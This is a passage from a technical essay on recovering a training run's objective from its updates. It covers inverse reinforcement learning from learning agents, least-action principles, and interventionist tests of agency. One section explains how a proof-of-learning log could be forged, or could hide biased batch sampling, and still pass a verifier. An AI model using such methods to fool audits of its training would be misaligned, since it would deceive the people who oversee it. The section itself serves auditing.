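In a training run, the update rule takes the place of the planner and the loss takes the place of the reward. With h = 0.2, each of these pairs gives the same steps from every starting point:

| Update rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | E = ½(x² + 4y²) |
| Gradient ascent | −E |
| Steepest descent under the metric with diagonal entries 1 and ¼ | ½(x² + y²) |
| Subtract 0.2x from x and 0.8y from y, whatever the loss | Zero, or any other function |

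We can choose either of the first two rows as long as we keep each loss with its own update rule. But if we took −E from the second row and ran gradient descent on it from (1, 1), we would move to (1.2, 1.8), away from the minimum of E. Similarly, an assistant that inferred −R from a person's behaviour and then tried to maximise it would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

In a training run, the update rule plays the role of the planner and, unlike a person's planner, is written down in code. If an investigator can read that part of the code, methods for inferring rewards under a known planner become relevant.

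### Watching an agent learn

An expert's behaviour shows the end result of learning. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) proposed watching an agent while it is still learning, because its mistakes can also show what to avoid.

They assume that the agent learns by soft policy improvement. Let Q(s, a) be the return that the agent would collect if it took action a in state s and then followed its current policy, with a bonus for keeping its later choices random. At each update, the agent makes the probability of a in s proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. Jacq and colleagues invert this in three steps:

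1. Take logarithms. This gives α log π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) plus a term that depends only on s, where π₂ is the new policy.
2. Recover the reward from Q, since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.
3. Treat the unknown term in s as a potential. It changes the recovered reward only by shaping.

The result is

α log π₂(a|s) + αγ × (the expected divergence between the old and new policies at the next state).

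For example, suppose there are two actions, nothing follows the choice, and α = 0.3. If the agent chooses the actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after an update, their rewards differ by 0.3 × log 9, or about 0.66. The formula is proportional to α, so an observer who assumes α = 0.7 gets every reward too large by a factor of 7/3.

When learning has finished, the old and new policies are equal and the formula reduces to α log π(a|s). Under this model, an observer can therefore infer the reward of a fully trained agent just as precisely as that of one still learning. The advantage of Jacq and colleagues' method is that the observer doesn't have to wait for an expert.

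The first test of the formula used a small grid world and exact knowledge of two policies. The initial policy was uniformly random and scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the same as one trained on the true reward.

In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 state-action pairs after each update and assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. Some of the learners did not use soft policy improvement.

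| How the learner improved | Learner's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps from the uniform policy towards the optimal one | 1.76 | 3.95 |

With Q-learning the observer did slightly worse, but by less than the spread between runs. The last row is the most surprising, because that sequence of policies didn't come from optimising a reward step by step. The observer assumed the wrong planner and still found a useful reward. But the scores measure only how well an agent does when trained on the recovered reward, and an agent could score well when trained on any of many inaccurate rewards.

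Jacq and colleagues also used MuJoCo, a simulator for jointed robots, with learners trained by a standard algorithm called PPO. They scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer started from a copy of that last policy and trained further on the reward it had recovered. It scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, so in these cases the recovered reward was good enough to improve on the learner's last policy. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the observer scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest that because the robot often falls early in training, the observer may have inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

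### Solving for the weights of a loss

Agents can get worse while they learn, which conflicts with the assumption of steady improvement. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume instead that the agent changes its policy's parameters along the gradient of its expected return. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the expected return and its gradient are sums with the same weights. Each observed step should equal the learning rate times this gradient, and their method, LOGEL, chooses the weights that minimise the total squared difference between the two.

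The same calculation applies to a loss. Suppose an investigator knows that a loss is a weighted sum of A = ½(x² + y²) and B = ½y², but doesn't know the weights a and b. The gradients are (x, y) and (0, y). If gradient descent goes from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.2), then

ha = 0.2 and h(a + b) = 0.8.

So ha = 0.2 and hb = 0.6. If the log gives h = 0.2, the weights are 1 and 3, and the loss is E. If h is unknown, we can't tell E from 2E, so only the ratio 1:3 is certain. LOGEL, the method of Ramponi and colleagues, has the same limit. When the learning rates are unknown, it alternates between estimating them and estimating the weights, but the two appear only as a product. In their grid-world test, Ramponi and colleagues normalise the true and recovered weights before comparing them.

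This is far easier than recovering an unrestricted function from one path, because a single step in a model with a billion parameters gives a billion equations for perhaps only two or three unknown weights.

The method fails if the gradients of the terms stay parallel. A run from (0, 1) never leaves the y axis, where A and B have the same gradient, (0, y). Every step gives only h(a + b) = 0.8, so a and b can't be found separately, however many steps are observed. The method is also unreliable when the gradients are nearly parallel. From (0.01, 1), the x coordinate moves by only 0.002. If that measurement is uncertain by 0.001, then a could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, even with h known, with b changing in the opposite direction to compensate. Ramponi and colleagues prove error bounds that likewise grow as the gradients approach linear dependence.

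LOGEL was tested in a grid world with five regions, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. It recovered the weights from a single learning step when the gradient estimates were accurate, but needed several steps with noisy estimates from five short trajectories. It also recovered the weights when the learner used Q-learning or two kinds of soft improvement. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on a learner that followed the gradient.

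An observer may still be unable to detect a constant reward in such a design. If every cell belongs to exactly one region and the agent never stops, raising all five weights by 1 adds the same amount to every policy's return. The expected updates don't change, so the observer has to fix one weight, or the sum of all five, in advance.

On MuJoCo's Reacher and Hopper, LOGEL found rewards that trained good policies, although learning on Reacher was slower. Its success on Hopper, where the earlier method failed again, is less impressive because the choice of features had already determined much of the reward. LOGEL only had to weigh two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, whereas the earlier method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

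Assuming the wrong update rule can also produce incorrect weights. Suppose the program minimises E using momentum, with h = 0.1 and β = 0.5. From (1, 1), its first two steps are (−0.1, −0.4) and (−0.14, −0.44). An investigator who assumes plain gradient descent will infer from the first step that b is 3 times a, and from the second that it is 3.7 times a. Either step alone fits perfectly, because two equations can always determine the two unknowns here. Only the disagreement between the steps reveals a mistake, and it doesn't show whether the mistake is in the update rule or in the list of terms.

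### Knowing less about the learner

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network that can represent many kinds of reward. They still assume that the agent uses SGD with a small, known learning rate. The observer sees only states and actions, so it has to estimate the agent's parameters by training its own network to copy the behaviour.

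An agent that is still learning may produce only a few trajectories before its policy changes. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive trajectories and fit one policy to each group. Larger groups reduce sampling error but mix policies that differ more. Their error bound has one term that shrinks with group size and two that grow with it.

This bound doesn't account for differences between the agent's parameters and the copy's. The steepest direction depends on the parameters used to measure distance, and the observer doesn't know the structure of the agent's network. Even if the copy always behaved identically to the agent, a gradient step in the agent's parameters need not correspond to a gradient step in the copy's. Sivakumar and colleagues report recovering rewards in simple motion-planning tasks, so this mismatch doesn't always prevent recovery.

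*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn under the much weaker assumption that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time. In the simplest case, with a single state, the observer can find good actions by predicting that the learner's last action was the best one. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee that its average error about the rewards themselves will approach zero.

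A learner that always chooses the first of three actions has no regret whether their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0 and 0, so its choices can't distinguish the two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a positive result for a learner whose choice probabilities depend exponentially on its reward estimates, if those estimates become accurate. How often it chooses each action then gives information about the size of the rewards, although the observer must fix their sum in advance.

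The no-regret assumption is about how well the learner does, while the exponential rule describes how it chooses. For training runs, knowing that a program succeeds in lowering its loss is like the first, and knowing its update rule is like the second. Knowing only that the program succeeds leaves many losses possible, as does the decrease condition.

### More environments and starting points

Further observations help when they provide new equations. The run from (0, 1) gave only h(a + b) = 0.8. A run from (1, 0) stays on the x axis, where B has no gradient, and gives ha = 0.2. Together the two runs determine both weights, which neither does alone. A run from (0, 2) would have added nothing, because it stays on the same axis as the first. The runs from (0, 1) and (1, 0) must also share a learning rate or have rates in a known ratio. If each has its own unknown rate, even the ratio of a to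 b remains undetermined.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites work by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues showing that combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. If such an agent pursues the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

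The left-or-right example shows why a second discount factor helps. At γ = 0.9, the original and shaped rewards both favour turning right. At γ = 0.6, an agent with the original reward would still turn right, while one with the shaped reward would turn left. Changing the discount factor therefore makes the ambiguity harmful, but it also lets an observer detect it by watching which way the agent turns.

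This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Cao and colleagues assume that they know the planner. For a training run, the corresponding assumption is that the update rule stays the same and only the data, the starting point or a known part of the loss changes. Changing a known part of the loss can also reveal the learning rate, h. Suppose an investigator adds the term x to the unknown loss and repeats the step from (1, 1). The gradient grows by (1, 0), and the step changes from (−0.2, −0.8) to (−0.4, −0.8), so h must be 0.2. The change in the step also rules out a program that takes the same steps whatever its loss.

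### Auditing a recorded run

An auditor usually has other evidence besides the path. Suppose a run is logged as gradient descent on A alone with h = 0.2. The step from (1, 1) should then be (−0.2, −0.2), but the recorded step is (−0.2, −0.8). An additional term 3B would produce the difference, (0, −0.6). If the auditor has a short list of possible hidden terms, they can use the equations above to estimate the terms' weights. In a large model, a list that omits the real term will usually fit badly, because a few weights have to account for the movement of so many parameters.

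Proof-of-learning is a scheme for showing that someone carried out a training run. The trainer records checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that the results are close to the recorded checkpoints. The verifier must allow a small tolerance because the same calculation can round differently on different hardware.

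Thudi and colleagues found that different data can produce nearly the same checkpoints, because a step depends on a batch only through its average gradient. In the running example, a batch with the losses x² and 4y² has the average gradient (1, 4) at (1, 1). A batch with the losses (x + y)² and (2y − x)² has the same average there, since its gradients are (4, 4) and (−2, 4). Either batch produces the step to (0.8, 0.2). At that point the average gradients are (0.8, 0.8) and (1.4, 0.2), so the second batch wouldn't reproduce the next step. But someone forging a log could choose a new batch for each step, and a large dataset contains an enormous number of possible batches.

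Baluta and colleagues replied that exact reproduction is different, and the algebra supports the distinction. If two different batches of the same size give exactly the same step, the difference between their average gradients is zero, which is a linear relation between the gradients of individual examples. So if those gradients are linearly independent, no other batch of that size from the dataset can give the same step. Two parameters allow at most two linearly independent gradients, which is why the forgery above was easy. If a model has more parameters than training examples, all of its gradients can be independent, but this still has to be checked.

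Whether an approximate forgery succeeds depends on how the verifier checks the log. Suppose a forged step misses by 0.001 in the y direction of E. With h = 0.2, each later step shrinks the error to a fifth of its size, but with h = 0.6, each step multiplies it by −1.4, so it reaches about 0.84 after 20 steps. A verifier who restarts from every recorded checkpoint never sees this growth, because each check begins with the error removed. Repeating a long stretch without restarting would expose the forgery when h = 0.6, but rounding errors would grow at the same rate, so a genuine log might also fail unless the verifier can reproduce the arithmetic exactly.

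A log can pass an exact check without showing which average loss the run descended. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of two examples, with losses x² and 4y², so that the average loss is ½x² + 2y². If the trainer draws the second example three times as often as the first, every step will match its recorded batch, but the average step will descend ¼x² + 3y². To detect this, the verifier has to check how the trainer chose the batches as well as what the program did with them.

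## What does the dispute over least-action principles in physics show?

Physicists have disagreed about whether a process that follows an exact rule is therefore aiming at something. In the 1740s Pierre Maupertuis claimed that moving bodies take the path that minimises a quantity he called "action", and he saw this as evidence of purpose in nature. Physicists kept a revised form of his principle but stopped treating it as evidence of purpose. Their reasons are relevant to training because gradient flow can also be described as following a path that, taken as a whole, minimises some quantity.

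### Action and stationary paths

A Lagrangian is a formula L that gives a number for each combination of position, velocity and time. For a thrown stone, L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The action of a path is L added up over the whole motion. We fix where and when the motion starts and ends, then compare the actions of different paths between those two points.

Suppose a stone of mass 1 leaves a hand and returns to it two seconds later, and gravity accelerates it downwards at 10 metres per second squared. Then L = ½ẋ² − 10x, where x is the height and ẋ the velocity. The path x = c(2t − t²) peaks at c metres and has action (4/3)(c² − 10c). The action is −32 if c is 4 or 6, and it is lowest, at −33.3, if c is 5, which is the height in metres that a real stone reaches.

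Close to the real path, the action hardly changes. A path is stationary if small changes to it have no first-order effect on the action, and this happens exactly when the path satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x.

For the stone, the equation becomes ẍ = −10, which is Newton's law. So we can describe the same motion either by following it from moment to moment or by comparing whole paths.

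### Why the principle looked purposive

The idea of least action began with Fermat, who showed in 1662 that light takes the quickest route between two points (Glick 2023, *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*). This explains how light bends when it passes from air into water. The quickest route depends on where the light ends up, so the outcome seems to explain what happens on the way. Philosophers call such explanations teleological.

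Leibniz welcomed this. According to *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough, 2009), he held that light follows the path that is unique in its "ease", meaning distance multiplied by the resistance of the medium. He thought that a law fixes the ray's path, and that following this law requires no more foresight than following the laws of collision. He also believed that every event has a complete mechanical explanation alongside the teleological one.

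Maupertuis defined action as mass times speed times distance, added up along the path, and called it the expense that nature keeps as low as possible. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that mathematics refuted this view without experiments or general arguments against purposes. The view requires that action be such an expense, that nature minimise it, and that the principle cover all physical processes.

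The least clear part was the idea that action is a supply that nature uses up. Euler, Maupertuis's ally, found that the sign of the action makes no difference and that the action contains an arbitrary constant. Neither would be true of a supply, because using it up differs from adding to it, and having none differs from having plenty. Since distance is speed times time, the action can also be written as mass times speed squared, added up over time. Leibniz had held that mass times speed squared is conserved, so critics could ask whether nature was using as little of the quantity as possible or merely keeping it constant.

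Nature does not always minimise, either. Suppose a circular mirror of radius 1, centred on the origin, reflects light on its inside from (−½, 0) to (½, 0). A ray that strikes the top, at (0, 1), obeys the law of reflection and travels 2.24. A route via a point 30° from the top would be only 2.19, so the real ray follows the longest of the nearby routes. Eighteenth-century critics cited concave mirrors as an objection to Maupertuis, but Veldman denies that the objection was decisive on its own. A defender could have replied that nature economises wherever the geometry allows a minimum.

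Accepting that reply means giving up the claim that the principle covers everything, which was already doubtful. Bodies at rest have no path and so no action, and Maupertuis had to write separate versions of the principle for equilibrium and for collisions. Euler tried to prove that the versions for rest and motion were equivalent, but his proof assumed that nature intends to be sparing, and it produced the wrong sign. He then wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum does not matter in nature. After 1753 he stopped defending the teleological reading but never retracted it in print, so the evidence that mathematics changed his mind is indirect.

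A mass on a spring has the same problem as the mirror. With L = ½(ẋ² − x²), a mass that stays at rest from time 0 to time T follows a stationary path with zero action. The alternative path a·sin(πt/T) has the same ends and the action

(a²T/4)(π²/T² − 1).

This is positive if T is less than π and negative if T is more than π. Over longer times, resting is a saddle point, because some small changes to the path lower the action while others raise it. The modern principle requires only that the action be stationary, so "least action" is a misnomer.

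### One motion, many Lagrangians

Even under the stationary principle, a motion doesn't determine a unique action. Adding the rate of change of any function G of position and time to the Lagrangian L changes the action by G's final value minus its initial value. This difference is the same for every path between the fixed endpoints, so the stationary paths don't change.

A particle with no forces on it has less trivial alternative Lagrangians. Let L be any function F of velocity whose second derivative is never zero. The Euler–Lagrange equation is then F″(ẋ)ẍ = 0, so the velocity is constant. Both ½ẋ² and −½ẋ² qualify, as does the exponential of ẋ. Constant velocity gives the least action under ½ẋ² and the greatest under −½ẋ², so we cannot infer from the motion whether action is minimised or maximised.

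In two dimensions, a mass on a spring that pulls equally in all directions obeys ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y. Two quite different Lagrangians give these equations:

½(ẋ² + ẏ² − x² − y²) and ẋẏ − xy.

For the second Lagrangian, the derivative with respect to ẋ is ẏ and the derivative with respect to x is −y, which gives the equation for y. Exchanging x and y gives the equation for x. No rescaling turns one Lagrangian into the other, and their difference isn't the rate of change of any G.

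The inverse problem of the calculus of variations is to find a Lagrangian for known equations of motion. Helmholtz found conditions that the equations must satisfy to have a Lagrangian, and *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians* (2026) credits Douglas (1941) with proving that these conditions are also sufficient. As *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems* (2017) explains, Helmholtz asked about the equations exactly as written. The later version of the problem lets us first multiply them by an invertible matrix, called the multiplier.

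Whether an equation with friction passes Helmholtz's test can depend on how it is written. For example, ẍ + cẋ + x = 0 describes an optimiser with momentum and very small steps on the loss ½x², where c is the friction. This equation fails the test unless c is zero, but multiplying it by e^(ct) gives the Euler–Lagrange equation of ½e^(ct)(ẋ² − x²).

According to *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014), a Lagrangian always exists for a system with one coordinate, as Sonin showed in 1886, a year before Helmholtz's work. A system with two coordinates may have none. For example, the system ẍ = x² + y² and ÿ = 0 has no Lagrangian because the conditions force two entries of the multiplier matrix to be zero, which makes the matrix non-invertible.

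When solutions exist, the multiplier plays much the same role as the metric in steepest descent. Suppose a ball rolls without friction on the running example, E = ½(x² + 4y²), so that ẍ = −x and ÿ = −4y. For any non-zero a and b, these are the Euler–Lagrange equations of

½a(ẋ² − x²) + ½b(ẏ² − 4y²).

The potential energy is now ½(ax² + 4by²). If a is 1, this is E when b is 1, ½(x² + y²) when b is ¼, and the saddle ½x² − 2y² when b is −1. The ball moves exactly as before in all three cases, whatever its starting point and velocity. A multiplier can turn the bowl into a saddle because it need only be invertible, whereas no metric could do so.

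Physicists usually want a Lagrangian with a particular symmetry, as *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians* points out. For the two-dimensional spring, this favours the first Lagrangian, since rotating the axes leaves it unchanged but alters ẋẏ − xy. This preference doesn't determine a and b for the motion on E, because that motion has no rotational symmetry.

Quantum theory can also distinguish Lagrangians that give the same classical motion. In Feynman's formulation, which Glick describes, every path between two points contributes to the result, with a phase proportional to its action, so the action matters even on paths where it isn't stationary. The two spring Lagrangians also give different quantum theories under the usual procedure, which pairs each position with a momentum, ∂L/∂ẋ, and forbids both from having exact values at once. The momentum paired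 with x is ẋ for the first Lagrangian and ẏ for the second. Only the first theory has a lowest energy, so an experiment on a quantum spring could rule one of them out. A deterministic training run gives us no such evidence, because the paths it didn't take have no effect on it.

### Gradient flow as a least-action path

Gradient flow fixes velocities and not accelerations, so the inverse problem doesn't apply to it directly. But it is easy to construct an action that gradient flow minimises. Take

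L = ½|ẋ + ∇f|²,

where x now stands for all the parameters. This is never negative, and it is zero throughout only if the velocity is always −∇f. Among paths with a given starting point and a free end, gradient flow on f therefore has the least possible action, and here the word "least" is accurate.

The construction is uninformative because it works for any smooth velocity rule v. If we replace −∇f with v, the motion that follows v minimises ½|ẋ − v|² in the same way. For example, v = (−y, x) makes a point circle the origin forever. This motion has least action in this sense, but it can't be descent on any function because its path is a closed loop.

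Even when v is a gradient, the equations of motion lose information about f. Expanding the square gives

½|ẋ|² + ½|∇f|² + ẋ · ∇f.

The last term is the rate of change of f along the path, so it doesn't affect which paths are stationary when both endpoints are fixed. The other terms depend on f only through |∇f|², so f and −f have the same Euler–Lagrange equation, ẍ = H∇f, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f.

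For E, this gives ẍ = x and ÿ = 16y. The same equations follow from −E and from two saddles. If the motion starts at (1, 1), its position at time 0.2 decides between them:

| End point at time 0.2 | The path is gradient flow on |
|---|---|
| (0.82, 0.45) | E |
| (1.22, 2.23) | −E |
| (0.82, 2.23) | ½x² − 2y² |
| (1.22, 0.45) | −½x² + 2y² |

With most other end points, the stationary path isn't gradient flow on any of the four. For example, a path that must end back at (1, 1) moves towards the origin and then returns. So the boundary conditions, not the equations, determine whether the path descends or ascends. Leaving the end free selects descent, because the best path must then finish with velocity −∇f. But this works only because the discarded term, in which we chose the sign of f, then affects the result again.

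An observer who sees the velocities can tell descent from ascent. The loss of information comes from replacing a rule for velocities with one for accelerations, because many more motions satisfy the second rule.

### Lagrangians for accelerated training

Optimisation researchers have used Lagrangians mostly for methods with momentum. Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, is a kind of momentum whose strength grows during the run. With very small steps it becomes

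ẍ + (3/t)ẋ + ∇f = 0,

which is the Euler–Lagrange equation of t³(½|ẋ|² − f). Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan (2016), in *A Variational Perspective on Accelerated Methods in Optimization*, extend this to a family called Bregman Lagrangians, which generates many accelerated methods. The family replaces ½|ẋ|² with a measure of distance built from a convex function ψ.

*A Variational Formulation of Accelerated Optimization on Riemannian Manifolds* (2021) relies on the fact that following a solution's path at a different speed gives a solution for another member of this family, with the same objective f but different time-dependent coefficients. This agrees with the view that a change of speed alone doesn't change the objective.

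But the choice of ψ brings back the trade-off between loss and distance. With ψ = ½(x² + y²), Nesterov's equation on E has the force terms x and 4y. With ψ = ½(x² + ¼y²), the loss ½(x² + y²) gives the same terms. If we drop the requirement that ψ be convex, the saddle ½x² − 2y² gives them too, with kinetic energy ½(ẋ² − ẏ²). So the accelerated motion from every starting point is compatible with all three functions.

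*On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015) connects the family to ordinary descent by treating rescaled gradient flow as the "massless limit" of a Lagrangian motion. A simple case is the Lagrangian e^(t/m)(½m|ẋ|² − f), which gives the equation of motion mẍ + ẋ + ∇f = 0 and becomes gradient flow as the mass m shrinks to zero. Unlike the squared construction, this Lagrangian keeps the sign of f, because the friction term has a definite sign.

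Some accounts of this work went further and described the accelerated path as the one that optimises the action. In *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method*, Zhang, Orvieto and Daneshmand (2021) found that the path is often a saddle point of the action instead. On a quadratic loss whose largest curvature is β, this happens whenever the time interval is longer than √(40/β), or about 3.16 for E.

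Their argument resembles the one for the spring. Adding a brief bump to the path raises the action, because the bump involves high velocities. A bump that lasts long enough lowers it, because the loss term then outweighs the kinetic term. With constant friction, the path always minimises the action if the friction is at least 2√β, but that is far too much friction for good acceleration on most problems. So with the settings that make the method fast, its path doesn't minimise the action over long runs. The method still lowers f, as it is meant to.

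The designer's role in these principles is explicit in more recent work. *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods*, published in 2026, treats problems with constraints, in which a method lowers a function with respect to the main variables and raises it with respect to the multipliers that enforce the constraints. Its Lagrangians give the potential one sign for the main variables and the opposite sign for the multipliers. The mathematician chooses these signs after deciding which variables should descend, a decision that the principle doesn't determine.

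The whole programme likewise starts with a given f, because its purpose is to design methods and prove how fast they converge. Nobody in it claims to recover f from a motion, and the examples above show that a Lagrangian alone wouldn't be enough to determine f.

### Does any purpose survive?

McDonough thinks philosophers have dismissed Leibniz too quickly. He finds in Leibniz a thin notion of teleology, on which an explanation is teleological if it appeals to an outcome and the behaviour adjusts to circumstances so as to bring that outcome about. The explanation need not involve a mind, or anything good for the object. A ray of light meets this standard, because moving the mirror changes its route but the new route is still unique in its ease.

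The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that poured water would then be purposive too, since it always settles into a level surface. McDonough replies that Leibniz could accept this, and that intuitions have been poor guides to nature. Ernest Nagel argued that a ball in a bowl and almost every other process that returns to equilibrium would also count, which would make the notion of purpose superfluous. The reply is that Leibniz wanted to know whether teleological explanations work in physics, and didn't need them to separate purposive processes from others.

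This defends thin teleology. Nagel's ball behaves much like gradient descent on E, so if the ball has a goal in the thin sense, a training run does too. But we still wouldn't know whether the run minimises E or another function with the same lowest point.

Bennett gives a more useful example, an imaginary lake whose water never rises far enough to drown the lilies on its banks or falls far enough to expose the shellfish below, because a higher lake has a larger surface and loses more water by evaporation. He calls it fraudulent to explain the water level by the protection of wildlife. McDonough agrees about this case because the lake would behave identically if the wildlife were gone. Similarly, a fall in the hinge loss during training on cross-entropy is a by-product if the program would make the same updates without that loss.

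Glick accepts that least-action explanations are genuine but doubts that they are teleological in the usual sense. A stationary value isn't the best value in any obvious way. Both end points are premises of the explanation, so the final position isn't a target. Any goal would have to be a feature of the whole motion. Glick instead treats the principle as a constraint on which laws of motion are possible, like the conservation of energy. The main support for this view is the principle's resilience, since it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity.

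He also rejects Yemima Ben-Menahem's claim that Feynman's theory removes the teleology by explaining the principle. In that theory, when the action is large, the contributions of most paths cancel, leaving only those near the stationary path. But the paths run through an abstract space of configurations, and their "interference" isn't clearly a physical process like the interference of ripples on a pond. Glick concludes that the derivation gives no causal mechanism to replace a purpose.

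Other philosophers ask what the untaken paths are. On one view, they are real possibilities, the system in some sense moves along all of them, and the action measures each path's tendency to become actual. A Humean, who regards laws as the best summary of everything that happens, can accept a law about whole histories without supposing that anything steers the system. Accepting such a law is harder for those who ground laws in the powers of objects, because powers act at each moment, whereas the least-action principle compares entire paths.

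All these readings assume a particular action. Anyone who ranks possible paths by their action must first justify choosing one Lagrangian over others, and the classical motion provides no reason for the choice. The constraint view is less vulnerable to this problem because it can be about the general form of the laws rather than the value of one action. But that form doesn't constrain gradient flow, since any smooth rule for velocities satisfies a principle of the squared kind.

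### A stone and a training program

Veldman's history and the mathematics show that we cannot infer a purpose from a variational principle, though they don't prove that nature has no purposes. The same inference fails for training. Even if an optimiser's path minimises an action, we cannot conclude that the optimiser is pursuing that action, or even that it is descending the function f that appears in the action.

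The analogy is weaker for E. A falling stone doesn't calculate anything, so physicists have only its motion to go on, and several Lagrangians fit that motion equally well. A training program calculates a particular gradient at each step and uses it to change the parameters. We can defend E as the objective by citing the causal role of this calculation, which is separate evidence from the shape of the path.

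The program also has no fixed end point like the one that made the stone and the light ray seem to have a purpose. It applies its rule to the current parameters without comparing complete paths. In this respect gradient descent is closer to Descartes's account of light, which follows a ray forwards from one instant to the next, than to Fermat's. Someone can therefore reject every purpose in physics and still hold that a training run minimises E.

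## Would changing the conditions of a run reveal its objective?

If the updates in a training run depend on the gradient that the program calculates, changing that calculation should change the updates. We can test any candidate objective similarly, by changing the conditions of the run and checking whether the candidate still predicts what happens. By this test, the objective is the function that keeps predicting the process when its conditions change. A contrived function can fit a single run perfectly, but it will usually fail if the run starts from a different point.

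Manipulability theories in the philosophy of causation use a similar criterion. They hold, roughly, that a cause is something we could use to control its effect. Some of these theories relied on free human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons for replacing this with the broader idea of an intervention, a change to one thing that affects the outcome only through that thing. A hardware fault that halved the learning rate would count as an intervention on it, but a programmer's edit to the learning rate that also changed the data would not.

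Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that explanations need generalisations that are invariant, or stay true under some range of interventions. The range can be narrow. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin, so they can't read. Skin colour makes a difference to literacy there only because of how that society treats people. A loss might likewise predict training well at one learning rate and badly at another.

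### Adaptation and recovery

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use interventions to decide whether a system is pursuing anything. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If the experimenter reduces this to 10% and the mouse learns of the change, it will choose left instead. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, but it would stop doing so if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, which shows that its position matters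 to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

The result can depend on what we count as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

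This suggests that a training process can aim at something, but the formal method requires the agent to choose the best available response to every change. Gradient descent on E = ½(x² + 4y²) doesn't do this, because it diverges if someone raises the learning rate to 0.6.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* proposes a different test, based on recovery. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after a disturbance. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from 1 with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it. Most computer code would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

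The essay's claim that the first guess can be any number is too strong. From −1 the program goes to −√2, at 0 it stops because the slope is zero, and from 23 it diverges. With a learning rate of 0.0001 it would recover from 23, so the range of disturbances it can recover from depends on the learning rate as well as the function.

Recovery is also weaker evidence about the function than about the target. The function (x² − 2)⁴ has the same two minima, and gradient descent on it also returns to them after small disturbances. To choose between the two functions, we have to look at how the program recovers as well as where it ends up.

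### One change at a time

The running example shows what each kind of change can reveal. Let E be the average of the losses on two examples, x² and 4y², and let the program use full-batch gradient descent with h = 0.2. We can compare four candidates:

- E, with the program's own rule that each step is −h∇E
- gradient flow on 0.55x² + 2.8y², which is the modified loss for h = 0.2, treated as a fixed function
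- gradient flow on the formula E + (h/4)|∇E|², with h updated whenever the learning rate changes
- ½(x² + y²), with the metric that gives a squared step in x a weight of 1 and a squared step in y a weight of ¼

Displacing the parameters during a run rules out many contrived functions. For example, it distinguishes E from the saddle ½x² − 2y², which fits a run along the x axis equally well. All four candidates still fit the run after the displacement, at least to the accuracy they had before.

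In plain gradient descent, moving the parameters during a run has the same effect as starting a new run from the new point, because each step depends only on the current parameters. With momentum the two differ, because the optimiser keeps its velocity when the parameters are moved. With h = 0.1 and β = 0.5, for example, the first step from (1, 1) is (−0.1, −0.4). If the parameters are then moved back to (1, 1), the next step is (−0.15, −0.6).

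Changing the learning rate eliminates the fixed modified loss. This table gives the factor by which each motion multiplies y during one step.

| Motion | h = 0.2 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Flow on E | 0.449 | 0.819 |
| Flow on 0.55x² + 2.8y² | 0.326 | 0.756 |
| Flow on the formula, with h updated | 0.326 | 0.803 |

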